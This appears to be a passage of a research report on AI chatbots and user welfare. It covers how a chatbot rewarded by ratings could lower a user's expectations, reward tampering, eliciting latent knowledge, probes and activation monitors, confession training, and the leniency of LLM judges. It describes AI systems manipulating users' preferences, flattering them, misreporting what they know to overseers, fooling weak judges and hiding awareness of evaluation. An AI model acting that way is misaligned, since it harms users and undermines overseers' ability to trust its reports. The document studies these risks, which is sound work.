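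Part of this may be the usual drift of extreme ratings towards the middle, since the chatbot always pushed in that direction. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because they concerned acts rated between 5 and 6 on average, which had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, but their only evidence is that people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Because this chatbot was told to persuade, the study shows that a chatbot can influence people, but not whether it would learn to do so to get better ratings from users. The experiments with simulated users described earlier are better evidence on that question.

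Asking about a feeling can also change it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. So a chatbot that asks Dana every evening how much her sister has drained her may strengthen the feeling it is supposed to record.

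### Removing the incentive

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study when a system can gain by interfering with the process that produces its reward in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They call an outcome an instrumental goal if the system can bring it about and doing so raises its reward. To find such goals, they draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for paths from the system's actions to its reward. In Dana's case, one path runs through her situation and another through her expectations. A path shows only that the chatbot might increase its reward by influencing what lies along it. If no path ran through her expectations, the chatbot would have no such incentive to change them.

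The paper illustrates the problem with a simple grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward settings mistakenly favour rocks. The agent can visit a user who corrects the settings, or change them itself by stepping on certain tiles. It gets the most reward by making both rocks and diamonds count, then collecting both. Dana's expectations are a person's equivalent of those settings.

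One remedy is to have the agent judge all its plans by its current settings, so that it gains nothing from more generous ones. But an agent that foresees how new settings would change its behaviour then has a reason to protect the current ones. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while a version that ignores this change in behaviour when it plans collects diamonds as intended. Applied to people, the remedy could stop a chatbot from lowering Dana's standards, but it could also give the chatbot a reason to keep her from revising them herself.

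For systems that recommend content, *Agent Incentives* (2021) describes a similar remedy. Developers would reward the system for the clicks they predict from a user's original opinions, so the system would gain no reward by changing those opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) warns that the remedy depends on the data behind the predictions. Developers usually base them on the behaviour of past users. If earlier recommendations influenced those users, the predictions already reflect that influence, and the system may still have an incentive to change opinions.

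In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea. They call something "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be, as is often true of people's preferences. The system then gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. For Dana, this means calculating her ratings as if she still expected an 8. Lowering her expectations then scores 5 in each month, or 10 in total, the same as doing nothing. Helping her make up with her sister scores 12, so the chatbot would now do that.

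But nobody can observe what Dana would have expected without the chatbot. Experiments alone can't determine this once effects build up over several steps, so developers need a model of how her expectations change. The chatbot could still lower her expectations by accident, for example by being such easy company that other people seem like hard work. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly robust to these effects. The expectations of someone who confides in a chatbot every evening and sees few other people may be less robust.

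### Whose standard should count?

Holding Dana to her original expectations assumes that they were the right ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their main example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her and supports her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it at the start.

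Carroll and colleagues describe a person's state of mind as θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change it. The same event can then have a different value for each θ, written R_θ. Adding up the rewards over time gives no definite answer until someone decides which θ to use at each step. In Dana's case θ is her level of expectations, and her total over the two months depends on the choice:

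| Standard used | Nothing | Making up with her sister | Lower expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she expected at the start | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| What she expects each month | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| What she expects at the end | 10 | 12 | 20 |

Carroll and colleagues say that systems that learn from clicks judge each moment by the standards people hold at that moment. They liken the usual training on human preferences to using people's final standards, since people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Both standards favour lowering Dana's expectations. In another of their examples, a system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. His original self values the first step at −100, but his changed self values each further step at +100, so the total becomes positive at the third step.

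Using the earlier self's standard avoids this result but has its own problems. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet becomes one and hates it. A system that followed his earlier ambition would keep him writing. A therapy chatbot that followed a client's initial preferences could encourage unhealthy patterns of thought because the client approved of them when he arrived.

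Someone has to work out what Dana would want if she knew the relevant facts, even if her informed self seems the fairest judge. She might learn that her sister had been trying to call her for weeks, or that her sister had been lying to her for years. If her sister had been lying, it would be sensible for Dana to expect less from her. A chatbot that has heard only Dana's side can't tell which is true, and if it learned from her approval, its guess may be biased towards what pleased her.

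Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which a system may act only if no standard the person could come to hold ranks the result below doing nothing. The rule works badly for Dana. It forbids helping her make up with her sister, because if she expected only a 3, she would already be content, and the awkward phone calls would lower her score by a point for no gain. It permits lowering her expectations, because by any fixed standard her situation is as good as if the chatbot had done nothing. The rule would give the right answer only if Dana's standard included an objection to the influence itself, which their model can represent only indirectly.

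They compare eight such rules and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They are still hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

### Contentment that comes from having little

Philosophers and economists worried about this long before chatbots. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is getting what you want, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't make him worse off. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on his account, the change happens without the person's awareness, to relieve the discomfort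 of wanting something out of reach.

According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are concerned with people who have learned to ask for little. Nussbaum examined this problem in women's lives in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001). Suppose a woman whose family never let her study or earn money says she is satisfied. On Sen and Nussbaum's approach, an assessor would also look at what she is able to do and be, what she values, and what she has reason to value.

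Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. A more modest claim is that contentment is weak evidence of a good life when deprivation or dependence would have produced it anyway. Suppose 80% of people with good social lives say they are satisfied, as do 40% of people with poor ones. Hearing that someone is satisfied then doubles the odds that her social life is good. If a chatbot persuades people with poor social lives to want less, and 75% of them then say they are satisfied, the same answer raises the odds by only about 7%.

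### Teaching, therapy and disability

Good teachers and therapists change what people want, and people often go to them for that reason. Kanwal and Tran note that societies deliberately shape preferences through moral education and anti-smoking campaigns. Anderson and colleagues argue that we trust mentors and therapists because they are willing to tell us things we don't want to hear. A chatbot that never influenced anyone's preferences couldn't do any of these things.

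Lowering someone's expectations isn't always wrong either. If Dana's sister had died, no phone call could improve the situation, and a good therapist would help Dana live with the loss. The chatbot's influence in the example is objectionable because a better option was available, and because rewards led the chatbot to change Dana's expectations without telling her.

Disability is a harder test for anyone who distrusts contentment. Many people with serious disabilities say that their lives are good, and they know what those lives are like, unlike most of the outsiders who sometimes explain such reports as adaptation to a bad situation. Dismissing their testimony because they have adapted means discounting it for the very experience that makes it informed. Adapting can also improve a person's life, not just how it seems to her. Someone who loses her sight may learn new skills, find work that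 suits her and come to care about different things, so that her situation improves along with her rating of it.

The fact that someone has adapted to her circumstances doesn't show that her report of her welfare is wrong. An assessor needs to know how she adapted, including whether she had other options, whether she knows what they are like, and whether anyone gained by making her content. Even when a report is right, it doesn't settle what she is owed. For example, a wheelchair user can be right to be satisfied with her life, but her satisfaction is no reason to leave the town hall without a ramp.

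### Where the views part ways

Two further cases illustrate the disagreement about acceptable influence. In one, Dana knows that her sister might reconcile with her but asks the chatbot to help her stop hoping for it. In the other, the chatbot secretly steers Dana towards making up with her sister, and her life improves.

Elster judges a preference by how it came about. He could accept Dana's request, since she may knowingly decide to want less and work at it, but he would have reason to object to the secret steering. Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation supports that objection, because people can't consent to or resist influence they don't know about. Sen and Nussbaum give more weight to what Dana can do afterwards. They could count the renewed friendship as a gain while regretting how it came about. They would worry about her request if it closed off a relationship she has reason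 to value.

Someone who equates welfare with life satisfaction would have to accept that even the chatbot in the original example made Dana better off. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* objects to such theories because of a similar result, which it calls "automaximisation": people could make their lives go better just by choosing easier standards. A hedonist would approve of the chatbot's influence only if Dana really felt better over the rest of her life, and would mind its secrecy only if that affected how she felt.

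Kanwal and Tran want people to endorse the changes on reflection, on the basis of accurate beliefs and without manipulation. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that people should remain able to revise their commitments. Endorsement after the fact can't be enough, because Alice endorsed her assistant's influence too. Dana's approval is better evidence if she agrees to the influence beforehand, or still approves after learning what the chatbot did, what it gained and what else it could have done. Even that wouldn't satisfy Sen and Nussbaum if she had already learned to ask for too little, but Elster would find it hard to justify overruling her clear and informed choice.

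## Could a system know that people are doing badly and report otherwise?

Suppose a company asks its chatbot how Dana is doing, and the chatbot reports that she is doing well when she is lonely. It may have lacked the information, because Dana never mentioned that her sister had stopped calling. It may have had the information but misjudged it, for example by taking her long evenings at home as a sign of contentment. Or it may have worked out that she was lonely and reported something else.

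The report is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. More facts about Dana's life would help a system that lacked them, and better training in judging people might help one that misread her. Neither would help a system that already represents her loneliness and reports otherwise. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened. In Amazon's customer-service study, for example, the judge that gave full marks to the failed T-shirt order may have overlooked the record of the missing change, or registered it and given a high score anyway.

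A system can know something in this sense without being conscious or intending to deceive anyone. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) suggest in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that a system most likely knows its answer is wrong if it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while claiming that the event didn't happen. For example, a system might predict that Dana will spend her birthday alone, yet report that she has plenty of company.

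### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues looked for a way to train systems to state what they know. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The AI may come up with a plan in which someone swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict what the camera will show, the AI has to account for the swap or tampering, but the predicted picture looks fine to the people watching.

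The same could happen with welfare. A company might train a model, the predictor, to forecast what its users will do next, such as when they will write and what about. Loneliness affects this behavior, so the predictor may form an internal estimate of how lonely each user is. The company then adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal workings and answers "Is this user lonely?" To train the reporter, a human checker labels transcripts in which the answer is clear, and the reporter earns a reward whenever its answer matches the label.

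Training could cause the reporter to be either a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's estimate into words, or a "human simulator", which predicts what the checker would conclude from the transcript and reports that instead.

| Transcript | Predictor's estimate | Checker's view | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user writes that she has nobody to talk to | Lonely | Lonely | Lonely | Lonely |
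| A user describes a weekend with friends | Not lonely | Not lonely | Not lonely | Not lonely |
| Dana chats cheerfully every evening | Lonely | Not lonely | Lonely | Not lonely |

The training set contains only transcripts like those in the top two rows, where both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward, so the rewards don't favor the translator. The reporters' answers differ only for people like Dana, whose transcripts look fine to a checker, and the company built the reporter to find people like her.

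When the checker makes mistakes, training favours the human simulator over the direct translator. If the company labels 1,000 transcripts and the checker marks 30 lonely people as fine because they hid their loneliness well, a direct translator with a perfect predictor matches 970 labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside. That is reasonable for a diamond in plain view, but much less so for feelings, which strangers often fail to recognise in what people write.

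The company could instead use people's own questionnaire answers as labels. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar fix, in which the labels come from the person who secretly operated the vault and so knows what happened. The reporter would then learn to recognise loneliness that a reader would miss. But it could also earn full reward by predicting what each user would say about herself. That may be good enough for loneliness, since people are seldom wrong about feeling lonely, but they are more often wrong about their interests. Dana would say that the chatbot's advice about her sister has been good for her, and the reporter would learn to repeat this, even if the predictor had learned from thousands of similar users that they come to regret such advice.

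Christiano and colleagues also limit themselves to concrete questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Whether Dana has seen her sister this month is such a question, but whether she is doing well depends on a theory of welfare. Even a perfect translator could supply only some of the facts needed to answer that.

### Why capability doesn't settle it

A more capable system would probably know more about Dana, but it would also be better at predicting what a checker would say about her, so it could become either a better translator or a better simulator.

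Training may settle on whichever is simpler, the translator or the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues argue that this depends on the size of the predictor. A small predictor might have a single number that tracks loneliness. The translator would only have to look it up, whereas the simulator would need a working model of how people reason. A very large predictor might make its forecasts from thousands of patterns in timing, wording and topic, none of which matches a human concept. Turning all of those into the word "lonely" could take more work than simulating a checker, which takes the same effort however large the predictor becomes. Making the system more capable could therefore tip training towards the simulator.

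Penalising reporters for the computation they use might favour translation over simulation. The predictor has already estimated how Dana is, and a translator can reuse that work, while a simulator has to reason through the transcript as a checker would. Christiano and colleagues consider this more hopeful than several other ideas, but it requires training questions hard enough that simulation takes a lot of computation, and they don't know how to guarantee that.

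Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across cases. If two users have nearly identical histories and only one says that she is lonely, a reporter that flags only her may be imitating a checker. But a reporter could learn to make its answers look consistent. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original paper, considers rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could get round this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a checker would find plausible.

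These arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it usually does. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. They say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. Researchers have to look inside real models to learn what happens in practice.

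### What a probe can show

While a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that tries to read something off these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the *x*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. Researchers choose the weights so that the score is high for, say, texts by sad people and low for other texts. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information about sadness that a weighted sum can extract.

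Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, applied probes to ten fairly small models. They used several thousand short accounts of emotional events, each labelled by its writer with one of 13 options. For example, the writer of "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" chose "pride". When limited to the same list, the models matched the writers' labels in about 40% of cases or somewhat more. Human readers manage about 50%, and guessing would give about 7%. The probes' accuracy rose up to the middle layers and then levelled off, at about layer 10 of 16 in the smallest model.

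The researchers then tested whether the models used the information the probes had found. They copied activations from a model's processing of one account into its processing of another, and checked whether its answer changed to the first account's emotion. Copying activations from the components that gather information from earlier words changed the answer mainly in the middle layers. In the smallest model, strengthening the activation pattern for "someone else caused this" also made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it made the model answer "guilt" more often.

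This is good evidence that the models represent a writer's emotion internally and use that representation to name it. But it can't show whether a model ever represents one emotion and reports another. Tak and colleagues analysed only accounts where the model's answer matched the writer's label, because they wanted to study cases where the models did the task correctly. That excluded thousands of accounts, including any in which a model represented sadness and answered "joy".

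A successful probe reveals little about what a model does with the information unless it is paired with an intervention like copying activations. A shop's receipts may be enough to work out which customers are pregnant, even if nobody at the shop has done so. Similarly, the signs of loneliness in Dana's messages leave traces in the activations, and a probe can learn to add them up even if the model never does.

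Even if the model uses a representation, that representation may not be a belief about Dana. It could stand for how she wants to appear, how a reader would describe her, or what tone the next sentence should have. A probe trained on a checker's labels can't distinguish these possibilities when they coincide. The probe is also a kind of reporter, and it may have found the model's prediction of the checker's opinion rather than a belief about Dana.

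A probe can also miss information that the activations contain. Tak and colleagues' linear probes did poorly on the early layers of the smallest model, but a small neural network did much better on the same activations.

A probe that disagreed with a model's report would not be enough to show that the model was misreporting Dana's loneliness. Researchers could also alter the representation they suspect encodes her loneliness and see whether the model's forecasts about her changed, such as whether she would accept an invitation. If the forecasts changed but the report stayed positive, the model would be using the information in its forecasts and leaving it out of its report. Tak and colleagues tested only the naming of emotions, so their results don't show whether this happens.

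### Turning activations into words

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both copies are rewarded for accurate rebuilding, which encourages the first to include information about the activation in its description.

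The descriptions include traits of the user that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. Anthropic also used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, they indicated that the model had recognised it was being evaluated but had not said so. The researchers checked their findings with other methods.

So a model's internal state can contain something important that its answers leave out. That makes misreporting about users more plausible, but what Claude left out concerned the test, and leaving something out is different from reporting the opposite. A user's occupation is also easier to verify than her loneliness. Answering the question requires comparing what a model represents about how a user is doing with what it reports, and neither result does this.

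The descriptions can also be wrong. Training doesn't directly reward them for being faithful or even readable, so a description could contain an invented detail and still help rebuild the numbers. Earlier tools also give reason for caution. Researchers had hoped to map a model's activations onto large sets of concepts, but these maps generally did no better than simpler methods at detecting lies, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field.

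Developers need such tools more as models improve, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which sets out the plans of the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Someone reading a newer model's written reasoning would therefore be more likely to miss what it had concluded about Dana.

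Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. A company would have good reason to investigate if such a monitor indicated that a chatbot had registered a user's distress but reported that she was fine. A monitor that found nothing would give the company little reassurance, since it can miss information that is there.

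### Rewarding honest admissions

An easier approach is to ask the model about its own conduct, but its answers to an ordinary questionnaire are a poor guide to its behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models to describe their own habits, such as how cautious or wordy they are, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The models' self-descriptions were highly repeatable, but their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09.

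Models' descriptions of how well they adapt to and engage with users had a correlation of 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's ratings. A company that checked a model's self-description only against an LLM judge could therefore be falsely reassured, although the size of the difference between the two correlations is uncertain because only 25 models were tested. The questions were about general habits, so a model might still describe a particular answer accurately.

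OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report honestly on its own answers. After answering, the model can write a second output, a "confession", that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

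The separation matters because it rewards the chatbot for admitting flattery. If flattering Dana earns 5 points and an honest confession earns 1 more, the chatbot gets 6 points when it admits the flattery and 5 when it denies it. If the developer deducted 3 points for admitted flattery, admitting it would earn only 3, and training would teach the chatbot to deny it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly.

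However, the model is still rewarded for flattery. In a later post quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's researchers compare confessions to an anonymous tip line that rewards wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained. Confessions can therefore expose bad behaviour without preventing it.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. How good that is depends on how often it broke them. If it did so in half of the cases, it failed to confess to about 9% of its violations, but if it did so in a tenth, the figure is 44%. OpenAI says that the model was very likely to confess when it misbehaved, and that when it failed to confess, it was usually confused about the instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake.

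The result was more surprising when researchers deliberately used a weak judge to score both answers and confessions. The model learned to give answers that fooled the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, until it reported nearly all its violations. OpenAI suggests that giving a true account with evidence is easier than inventing a consistent story that will get past the judge. This is encouraging, but the experiments were small, and OpenAI presents them as a proof of concept.

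The result also may not carry over to welfare. In one of the published examples, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences with those counts, then confessed that some labels were wrong. A judge can check that confession by counting words, but it has no comparable way to check whether Dana is lonely, so it might reward whatever conclusion the chat seemed to support best. A human simulator would earn its reward by giving that conclusion.

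Confessions look more promising when they are about the chatbot's own conduct. A judge could use the transcript to check whether a chatbot had taken Dana's side after hearing only her account. But if the chatbot had reasoned its way to believing that agreeing was good for her, as models did in the experiments on motivated reasoning, it could honestly report that it had served her interests.

OpenAI describes tests for scheming, exploiting loopholes, breaking instructions and making things up, but doesn't mention testing for harm to users. OpenAI's more recent *How we measure alignment* lists several kinds of failure covered by tests of its GPT-6.2 models. The closest to a false welfare report is misleading users about obstacles that stop the model from completing a task. Other tests check whether models follow the company's written principles, which discourage sycophancy, so some may indirectly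 concern users' interests. OpenAI also reports that its automated auditors found models inventing replacement records without telling the user. Models can evidently misreport their own work, but this doesn't show how often they misreport what they have detected about a person.

Researchers could adapt the confession method to find out. After a conversation, the model would write a private report on how the user was doing, and earn a reward for matching what she said in a later interview. This reward would not affect the one for the conversation. The researchers would then compare the private report with one the model writes expecting the user to read it. If the private reports were more negative and more accurate, the model had probably been withholding bad news, although the extra training might also have improved its judgement. If the two reports matched, the model might be honest, or it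 might have misjudged the user in the same way both times.

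## Can AI systems and their makers judge their own effects on users?

A company that wants to know how Dana is doing can give her chatbot transcripts to an LLM judge that never spoke to her and gains nothing by pleasing her, instead of asking the chatbot itself. But the judge is often a version of the same model, and even an honest judge can be too generous. The company also writes the judge's questions and decides what to publish, so it can choose questions that its product is almost certain to do well on.

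### How LLM judges rate care

Therapy is a useful test of an AI judge because trained people can score the same responses. In *Mind Companion*, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026) built a therapy chatbot with an animated face, for use under a clinician's supervision. They picked out emotional moments from transcripts of real therapy sessions and had language models write alternatives to the therapist's responses. Eleven mental health professionals then rated ten pairs of responses on a scale of 1 to 7, without knowing which came from the therapist and which from GPT-5.2. A smaller OpenAI model, o3-mini, judged the same pairs.

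| Average overall rating | Professionals | LLM judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's responses | 5.30 | 6.65 | +1.35 |
| Therapists' responses | 3.52 | 4.47 | +0.95 |

The judge rated both too highly, especially GPT-5.2. It gave all ten of GPT-5.2's responses a perfect 7 for avoiding anything counterproductive, while the professionals gave them an average of 5.10.

Kamber and colleagues conclude that the judge is still reliable for comparisons, because it ranked GPT-5.2 above the therapists, as the professionals did, and its scores correlated with the professionals' at 0.72 to 0.86. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only two sources to rank, a coin toss would get the order right half the time. The published averages and spreads also suggest that a judge that could only tell GPT-5.2's responses from the therapists' would have reached a correlation of roughly 0.7 to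 0.8. Telling them apart was probably easy, since GPT-5.2's responses in the wider test were nearly three times as long.

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, ran a much larger comparison. They collected 1,000 messages from people seeking help, each with one response written by a person and nine by language models. Three people with psychiatric training and four LLM judges scored the responses from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. All four LLM judges scored empathy higher than the human raters did, by 0.58 to 0.82 points. Their scores for how informative the responses were came closer to the human ratings, differing by −0.14 to 0.46 points.

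The judges ranked the sources of the responses well on guidance and information, fairly well on empathy, and poorly on safety. The poor safety result is partly explained by the experts' average safety rating of about 4.7 out of 5, which meant the sources hardly differed. Even so, the result offers no reassurance that such a judge could catch the rare dangerous response.

Even the good rankings may partly reflect how easy it is to tell human-written responses from the models' responses. Badawi and colleagues' published averages imply that the experts scored the human responses about 2.8 for empathy and the nine models' responses 3.6 to 4.6. A judge could get much of the ranking right just by recognising the human responses and marking them down. This may be why the ranking figures for empathy are so uncertain. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts on the order was 0.84, with an interval of 0.33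 to 0.89.

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, gave their judge a more structured task. The judge read conversations between chatbots and simulated patients, and scored the chatbots on a scale that supervisors of cognitive behavioural therapy already use to rate therapists on 11 skills, such as setting an agenda and giving homework. It received a description of the scoring and examples of each skill. Its scores correlated with those of two licensed practitioners at 0.56 on average, nearly as high as the correlation of about 0.58 between the two practitioners' scores.

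The researchers then trained a small chatbot to earn high scores from this judge, which could have taught it to exploit the judge's weaknesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's average rating rose from 0.16 to 0.59, and the practitioners' rose from 0.15 to 0.57. So LLM judges don't always inflate their ratings, and higher ratings after training can reflect real improvement.

The averages matched closely, but the judge made errors in opposite directions. It gave the untrained chatbot 0.58 for interpersonal effectiveness, which includes warmth, where the practitioners gave 0.38, and it was too harsh on several practical skills. Like the judges that Badawi and colleagues tested, it was most generous about the qualities that make a conversation feel kind. It caught about 90% of the unsafe behaviour that practitioners had marked, but the published scores imply that roughly six in ten of its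 warnings were false alarms.

An AI judge can also get rankings wrong. In *PATIENTACT*, Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied simulated clients, which developers use to train counsellors and test therapy chatbots. Their clients hold back painful memories until they trust the therapist. GPT-5.4 and ten people with a background in psychology rated how realistic the clients were on five qualities. GPT-5.4's ratings correlated with the people's at only 0.09 to 0.37, depending on the quality. The researchers then removed the step in which the simulation works out how the client feels before replying. People rated the resulting clients as less realistic on all five qualities, but GPT-5.4 rated them as more realistic on all five, so a developer who relied on its ratings would have left the step out.

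### Right order, wrong level

The earlier model of a report, with its systematic error split in two, explains how a ranking can be right when the scores are not:

score = quality + leniency + bonus for its own family + random error

If a judge overrates everything by the same amount, its leniency cancels out when it compares two chatbots, but not when it checks one against a fixed standard. Suppose two chatbots deserve 4.2 and 3.6 out of 7 for the care they give, and the company calls anything above 5 good. A judge that is 1.2 points too lenient gives them 5.4 and 4.8. The order and the gap are still right, but the first chatbot is wrongly rated good.

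Badawi and colleagues measured these two kinds of agreement separately. Let *V* stand for variance, or how much scores spread out for a given reason:

consistency = V(sources) / (V(sources) + V(residual))

agreement = V(sources) / (V(sources) + V(raters) + V(residual))

The extra term, V(raters), reflects the difference in overall generosity between the judge and the experts. For GPT-4o's empathy scores, consistency was 0.84 and agreement was 0.29. These figures imply that the variance from differences in generosity was more than twice the variance from real differences between sources.

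A company that knew how lenient its AI judge was could subtract that leniency from the scores, which would correct the averages but not the scores of single conversations. The empathy scores GPT-4o gave had a mean squared error of 1.39, and its average leniency of 0.82 points accounts for 0.67 of that (0.82²). The remaining 0.72 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.85 points on a five-point scale. The company would also have to measure leniency on cases like those it wants to assess, since Kamber and colleagues' judge was more lenient towards GPT-5.2 than towards therapists.

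To claim that "our users are doing well," a company needs to know how well users are doing in absolute terms, which is what the judges assess worst. A judge's leniency matters less when the company claims only that users of the new version are doing better than users of the old one, provided the judge treats both versions alike.

### When the judge is a relative

Self-preference, the third term in the formula, is the tendency of an LLM judge to score its own output or that of related models too high. It doesn't cancel out when a company compares its chatbot with a rival's. If the company's chatbot deserves 4.2 and the rival's 4.6, a bias of 0.75 points puts the company's chatbot ahead. Bodhwani and colleagues found a same-family bias of that size, on a seven-point scale, in their customer-service study. When a company compares two versions of its own chatbot, the bias may cancel out, but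 it still inflates both scores.

Shared training is one plausible cause. If a developer trained a family of models to treat a reassuring tone as part of a good answer, the chatbot will use that tone and the judge will score it highly. Sabour and colleagues suspect something similar, since GPT-5.4 was judging text from the related GPT-4o. But every version they compared ran on GPT-4o, so a general preference for text from related models would have raised all the scores. Their explanation works only if some versions sounded more like an ordinary GPT answer than others.

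Self-preference is probably not the main reason for inflated scores. Badawi and colleagues excluded the scores that Claude and Gemini judges gave models from their own families, and the judges still overrated empathy by 0.64 and 0.70 points. In Kamber and colleagues' full test, the OpenAI judge gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 6.47, almost the same as GPT-5.2's 6.53. LLM judges seem to overrate fluent, caring prose regardless of which model wrote it, and this larger bias would remain if a company replaced its own judge with a competitor's.

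A model that rates a conversation it took part in may also fail to notice its effect on the other person. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) describes a pilot in which four of the researchers' laboratory colleagues talked to a small humanoid robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. One participant rated the conversation's strangeness at 4 in every turn, while the model rated it at 1 or 2. Another participant's rating rose from 2 to 5 as the robot began talking about its inner processes, but the model's stayed at 2. The model's ratings nearly matched those of a third participant. A pilot with four colleagues can't show how common this failure is, but it is a problem for self-assessment because the model missed a reaction that its own behaviour had apparently caused.

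### What a change of tone can show

Anthropic usually has Claude read the conversations when it studies how people use Claude. In the company's 2025 study of emotional conversations, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the tone of users' first three and last three messages. A general tendency to rate leniently shouldn't matter, because the study compares the two ratings. The result could still be misleading in several ways besides the one Anthropic's researchers mentioned in their footnote.

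Anthropic instructed the model to rate a message as neutral if it contained no clear sign of emotion. On its scale, moving from "negative" to "neutral" adds half a point, so a user who starts by describing her misery and ends by asking what time the clinic opens counts as having improved. So does a user who gives up on being understood and changes the subject. The analysis also required at least six messages from the user, which excluded anyone who found Claude's first replies useless or upsetting and left after three.

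The most common result was no change, and large changes in either direction were uncommon. Anthropic found this reassuring and listed among its main findings that the small average rise suggests Claude doesn't reinforce or amplify negative patterns. Further down, the researchers wrote that they hadn't studied emotional dependence and had no data on individual users over time.

The reassuring reading is uncertain because a harmful chatbot could also improve users' tone. Suppose Dana arrives each evening angry with her sister, the chatbot agrees with her, and she leaves calmer, with a better tone than she started with. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, flattery had much the same effect on people's feelings after a session. One would therefore expect tone to improve with either a helpful or a flattering chatbot. The improvement in tone is better evidence against a cruder failure, in which users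 grow more despairing as they talk.

The same study reports that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. To check how well Claude had labelled pushback, three people reviewed 100 conversations, and Claude agreed with them 89.8% of the time. If pushback was as rare in those conversations as elsewhere, a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed about as often. Pushback may have been more common in the sample, because it came from users who had sent the company feedback or reported a problem. Without the number of cases in which people saw pushback and Claude didn't, the agreement rate is weak evidence that Claude can recognize pushback.

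### Questions that nobody can check against the text

Anthropic (2026) has since let outside researchers choose the questions. In a pilot that began in February 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations through a tool called Anthropic Insights. Researchers write a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and a program groups the answers into categories. The researchers see only the categories, Claude's descriptions of them and the number of conversations in each. To protect users' privacy, nobody, including Anthropic's staff, reads the conversations.

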